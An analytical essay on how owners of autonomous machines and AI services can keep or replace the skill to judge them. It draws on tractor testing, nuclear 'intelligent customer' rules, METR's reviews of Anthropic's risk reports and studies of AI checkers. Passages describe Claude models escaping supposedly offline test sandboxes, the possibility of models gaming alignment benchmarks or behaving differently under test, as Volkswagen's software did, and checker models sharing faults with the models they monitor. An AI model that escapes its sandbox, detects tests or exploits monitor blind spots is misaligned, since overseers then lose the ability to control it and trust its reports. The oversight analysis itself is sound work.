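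The survey also measured how people rated their own ability to check answers, but did not test that ability. Suppose 86% of people think they can check difficult answers, but only 60% can. If the first figure falls to 68%, people have become better at judging themselves, but their ability to check may not have changed.

The researchers marked participants' answers to four maths problems. On the hardest one, in the last round, 93.8% said the AI's answer was correct, but only 47.8% of participants' answers were. The two percentages seem to describe different groups, since only people who had used ChatGPT rated its answer. The first fits 15 of 16 people and the second 11 of 23. If those counts are right, at most 11 of the 16 ChatGPT users had the correct answer, so at least four people were confident and wrong. This is a sign of overconfidence, but it comes from a handful of people and one problem.

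Better evidence on self-assessment comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 programmers worked on their own open-source projects and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to a February update from METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later post, METR (2026) reported that the programmers had overestimated AI's time savings by 40 percentage points on average. They therefore believed AI had shortened their work by roughly a fifth when it had lengthened it by about that much.

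The speed result is out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers left out of the experiment the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

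The misjudgement is still informative whether AI speeds programmers up or slows them down. Both samples were experienced, with a median of about ten years in the later one, yet the first group got even the direction of the effect wrong. This error could arise without any loss of skill, because a programmer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Owners would do better to time some jobs with and without the machine before trusting a feeling that it saves time.

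METR's second experiment also had trouble getting people to work without AI, a problem that will affect any study of unaided skill. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. People who are reluctant to do a job unaided may still be able to do it, but they will get no practice if they always avoid it.

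### From individuals to organisations

These studies tested individuals, while the buyer of an autonomous service is often a company. If a company's reviewer gets worse at catching errors, the company can compensate by adding another reviewer. Suppose a reviewer used to catch 75% of errors and now catches 55%. Two such reviewers working separately would together catch about 80%, if their misses are unrelated. The company's judgement would be as good as before but cost twice as much, which is what the weak claim predicts.

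Two reviewers may well tend to miss the same errors. If both learned the job from the same vendor's training material, or both accept answers that sound fluent, the second reviewer adds little. Discussion between them may not solve this. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams of medical students in simulated emergencies and other cases. The students' confidence exceeded their accuracy, and team discussion narrowed the gap but did not close it.

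Companies also lose skill when experienced staff leave, and these studies don't measure that loss. A company can regain the skill in a day by hiring someone, but a person who has forgotten it can't relearn it that quickly, however motivated they are. Evidence about forgetting therefore applies best to a farmer who works alone, or to a company whose few reviewers have stayed for years without doing the work.

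The researchers also had a way to know the right answer, which buyers often lack. A laboratory could confirm an adenoma in the Polish study, and Shen and Tamkin had a marking scheme. A company that buys business advice has no such way to check, so its staff could lose their judgement, or never have had any, without anyone finding out. No vendor in these studies withheld records or adjusted its work to how closely people were checking.

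In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents erodes the skill it requires. They recommend that employers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and help them retain their knowledge of the underlying work. The paper reports no experiment, and the mixed results from colonoscopy are a reason to test these measures before spending much on them.

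A company can test whether its own staff can still judge a task by planting known errors in the work they review. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Repeating the test every six months, with new errors of similar difficulty, would reveal a large decline if there were one. Comparing reviewers who still do some of the work with those who don't would give a first indication of whether practice helps.

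## Independent tests and retained experts as substitutes for the owner's own skill

Instead of relearning the work, a farmer who does badly on a test with planted errors could hire an inspector who does well on that test, or buy only machines that a laboratory has passed. The farmer's own skill may not matter much if someone trustworthy can judge the machine for them. Nebraska's farmers began relying on such a laboratory more than a century ago.

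### Nebraska's tractor tests

In 1916 Wilmot Crozier, a farmer in Osceola, Nebraska, bought the cheapest model from the Ford Tractor Company of Minneapolis. The company had nothing to do with Henry Ford. According to History Nebraska's *Tractor Testing in Nebraska*, it had hired a man called Ford and used his name to confuse buyers. The tractor kept breaking down, as did its replacement and the Bull tractor Crozier bought next. Finally, a used Rumely OilPull worked better than its maker had advertised, according to Farm Progress.

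Crozier entered the state legislature in 1919 and helped write a law that made sellers prove their claims. It passed almost unanimously, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927*. The law required a company to get a state permit before selling a new tractor in Nebraska. To get one, the company had to let engineers at the state university test its advertised claims. It also needed a parts warehouse and a repair facility in the state.

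The engineers measured fuel consumption and two kinds of power. For belt power, the tractor drove a belt connected to a machine that provided resistance. For drawbar power, which few farmers could have measured at home, the tractor pulled a heavy load car around a track while a gauge recorded the pull. Drawbar horsepower is the pull in pounds times the speed in miles an hour, divided by 375, so a tractor that pulls 3,000 pounds at 2.5 miles an hour delivers 20 horsepower.

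According to a history published by the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020), the law drove out disreputable manufacturers, and tractors without a successful test became hard to sell even in other states. Roger Hoy, who wrote it, directed the laboratory and so had reason to think well of it, and he notes that the Great Depression also eliminated many tractor makers. The effect of a later change is clearer. The laboratory began measuring noise in 1971 at farmers' request, and manufacturers started competing to make quieter tractors as soon as the results appeared.

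None of these measurements would have shown Crozier how often a tractor would break down. The law dealt with breakdowns by requiring repair facilities. It also judged each tractor against the seller's own claims, so a weak tractor could pass if its maker promised little. But the published results let farmers compare models, so a maker could lose sales by promising little.

### Testing a machine that changes after sale

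A Nebraska test suits a machine that doesn't change after the test. Changing emission rules once led manufacturers to introduce new models every three to five years, and this alone greatly increased the demand for testing. A vendor that updates a sprayer every six weeks changes it at least 26 times as often.

The laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the whole test after every update. It could keep one sprayer on the same updates as customers' machines and drive it past the same arrangement of potted weeds each time. If the short test cost $5,000, testing nine updates a year would cost $45,000, or $9 each if split among 5,000 owners. The laboratory should buy the sprayer through an ordinary dealer and vary the course, because a manufacturer could otherwise make the machine perform better in the test than in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions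 tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

Testers of AI models already have to deal with several versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards against biological misuse. Versions with full production safeguards consistently refused requests for help with evading screening, but an early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The work took less than three weeks, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the model's release. A buyer who had seen only the early result would have misjudged the later variant.

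There was no universally accepted performance test for autonomous tractors when an undergraduate dissertation, *Development of Comparative Test Protocols for the Assessment of Autonomous Tractor Performance* (Torrance, 2020), proposed one. It covered perception, steering, turning at the end of a row and human override. A John Deere 6120R scored 8.3 out of 10, but Torrance couldn't try the obstacle detection tests on the machines available. A farmer who saw only the score might think the tractor was nearly ready to work alone, even though nobody had tested whether it could detect obstacles, which driverless work depends on.

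The international standard ISO 18497 covers the safety of autonomous farm machinery, including protection from obstacles and ways to verify it. But a tractor can stop safely for people and still plant too shallow, and no comparable standard for the quality of driverless fieldwork appears to be in general use. A simple permit rule requiring a demonstration might still help. If Burks Tractor's allegations are true, any official who had asked Monarch to show its "fully autonomous" tractors working would have found the problem before a dealer bought ten of them.

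### Keeping an intelligent customer

Operators of British nuclear sites may hire contractors for much of the work, but they must judge that work themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its guidance *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, expects each operator to be an "intelligent customer". If a contractor replaces a cooling pump, for example, the operator must understand why the job is necessary, specify what the pump has to do, supervise the work and carry out a technical review of the result before accepting it. The requirement applies to the organisation as a whole, so no single employee needs all the relevant knowledge.

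After a digger cut the power supply to part of the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland in 1998, the Health and Safety Executive and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency audited the site's safety. They concluded that repeated reorganisation had weakened the operator's management and technical base and left it too dependent on contractors. This is some of the better evidence that an owner who outsources work can lose the ability to judge it. The loss occurred as expertise moved out of the organisation, though, so the case provides little evidence about whether individual engineers forgot anything.

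The intelligent customer rule is based on the assumption that people who no longer do a job can still judge it if they keep up their knowledge. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, but the existence of the rule is not evidence that the assumption is right.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for computing services it buys. It must keep a register of its contracts, and for important functions it needs audit rights and an exit plan. Managers must keep their knowledge of technology risks up to date, and whoever audits a complex service must have the right skills. The act puts less weight on technical understanding than the nuclear guidance does, but it specifies the rights a customer needs to use that understanding.

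A small bank can hardly audit Amazon or Microsoft on its own, so the law also has EU supervisors examine the most important providers directly. The supervisors named 19 of these providers in November 2025. They can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. But this supervision is about security and keeping services running, so a bank's lending software could meet every requirement and still turn down good borrowers.

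Some companies keep expertise in what they outsource even when no regulator requires it. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) studied aircraft engine makers that bought parts of their control systems from suppliers. The engine makers kept knowledge of technologies they didn't produce because those technologies advanced at different speeds, and a change in one component could have unexpected effects on the rest of the engine. A supplier that knew only its own component might not notice those effects.

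Farm machines can interact in similar ways. A new planter that leaves more old stalks on the surface could hide weeds from the sprayer's cameras, even though both machines work as specified. An inspector who tests only the sprayer might blame its software. The farmer may be the only person who knows that both machines changed that year.

### Where inspectors learn the job

A retained expert must have learned the skill somewhere. *Vendor*, a column on outsourcing in Communications of the ACM, describes companies that proudly kept senior software work in-house while outsourcing the routine programming. Their senior staff had usually started as novice programmers, so the companies were giving away the jobs in which the next generation would have learned. The columnist also warns that vendors may take over cost estimates and progress reports, so the client sees only what the vendor shows it.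 These are one practitioner's observations, but they match the "Missing Junior Loop" in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

Catalini and colleagues add a second threat, the "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts turn their knowledge into examples that train AI, and the AI then replaces them. For example, an inspector who labels 50,000 photographs of badly planted rows may give the farm's vendor a planting detector good enough to replace the inspector, which would leave the vendor in control of that expertise.

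Test laboratories can train people who haven't first had a career in the trade. Nebraska's employs up to 30 students part-time each semester, and they do much of the testing work alongside its staff and manufacturers' engineers. The students get their practice by judging machines, and former students now work throughout the equipment industry. This is a partial answer to the Missing Junior Loop, although someone has to pay for the laboratory. Catalini and colleagues suggest treating the means of verification as a public good, as Nebraska in effect did.

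The same laboratory shows how hard it is to keep experts independent. Carlton Zink, a long-serving chief engineer there, left in 1943 and went on to work for Deere. Hoy came from Deere to run the laboratory. Industry experience probably made both better at their jobs, and nothing suggests that either favoured the company. But in a small field, the people who understand the machines best have often worked for a manufacturer or hope to work for one.

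### METR's access to Anthropic

Some risks are beyond any customer's ability to judge. A company can test whether Claude sorts its emails correctly, but not whether Claude might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, a problem called misalignment. METR reviews such risks, and the public can read its conclusions for free.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the report's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

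METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only that version would have been too optimistic.

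A verdict that relies on a model's capabilities being limited is only as good as the measurement of those capabilities. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 thirty-eight of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Alignment tests have a different weakness. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Writing in a personal capacity about evaluators including METR, Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might undermine human control.

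An outside reviewer can still catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

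Evaluators' access has varied a good deal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team had. Based on this fuller access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

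Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, which is much better than saying nothing about them. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their evidence so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are any good. Here outsiders mostly have to trust METR, so its review is itself partly a credence good.

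*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor with close personal ties to a client.

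The objection about authority seems the stronger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The social ties haven't stopped METR from calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in one year. They might still affect the doubtful cases, which outsiders can't see because of the redactions.

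### AI as the checker

A second AI model could check the first one's work for a few cents, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. This works very well when the right answer is exact, as with a formal proof or an email that staff have already sorted. The second model can also search far more records than people could read.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. People would have needed about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million at a minute each. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

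Finding four out of four incidents gives limited reassurance, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier AI-run search of 141,000 transcripts had also missed a set it should have covered. Anthropic found the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer.

Errors that the two models share are a bigger problem. Suppose that an AI agent gets 100 of 1,000 jobs wrong:

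| | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The checker misses a fifth of errors at random | 80 | 20 |
| The checker can't see half the errors, and misses a fifth of the rest | 40 | 60 |

A manager who sees only the number of errors caught might conclude that the agent in the second row is doing better work.

Models seem to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which could mislead people too. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so using a model from another vendor to check the first may help less than an owner would hope.

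In an experiment summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues showed that a checker can miss a fault it shares with the model it checks. They used "activation oracles", models trained to explain in words what is happening inside another model. They built one oracle from a model with a planted fixation on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each was poor at detecting its own fixation but caught the other. The pattern also appeared in 20 models with secret words. These quirks were artificial, and a real shared fault might be easier or harder to detect, but the result is a good reason not to build a checker from the model it checks.

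Judging research is harder still because there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

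The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. A model that guessed would average 50% and would score 60% or more about one time in 25. Since the researchers tested many models, even the best score could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test is a poor way to rank the models.

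The human experts weren't very reliable either. Before the discussions and the filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project worked, so the models were judged against the experts' opinions. A model that disagreed with them could occasionally have been right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are reviewers' scores too. A company that buys strategic advice from an AI would have the same difficulty checking it with a human consultant as with a second AI.

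### Choosing who judges

The substitutes compare roughly as follows:

| | Cost to the owner | Independence | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test laboratory | Low, because many buyers share it | Good if the law requires the test | Later updates and conditions on a particular farm |
| Owner's own expert | A salary or fee | Good, unless the expert also works for vendors | Faults that only the vendor's data would reveal |
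| Regulator | Mostly indirect | Good, with legal powers | Whether the service suits this customer |
| Evaluator invited by the vendor | Often nothing | Depends on the vendor's permission | Evidence the vendor withholds |
| Second AI | Often cents per check | Depends on who built and configured it | Errors it shares with the first |

An owner of a common machine can get most of what they need from the first row and an occasional inspection. An expert at $100,000 a year would cost a single farm more than the vendor's work is likely to save, but 40 farms could share one for $2,500 each. Owners of unusual machines have fewer people to share an expert with, and the vendor may employ everyone else who understands the machines.

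The owner also has to judge whoever inspects the work. An expert paid by the hour, for example, may find more to inspect than necessary. Judging the inspector is usually easier than judging the work, because an owner can test an inspector without being able to do the inspector's job. A farmer who can no longer recognise shallow planting in a field can still sow 20 short stretches of row too shallow by hand and see how many the inspector reports. If the inspector finds 18, their true detection rate is probably between 70% and 97%. The farmer should also count false alarms.

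An inspector can't fully determine what counts as good work for the owner. They can report that the sprayer missed 5% of the weeds, but whether that is acceptable depends on the farmer's debts, plans for next year's crop and willingness to pull weeds by hand. If the farmer also leaves that decision to the inspector, the inspector may measure the machine's performance accurately but judge it according to somebody else's interests.
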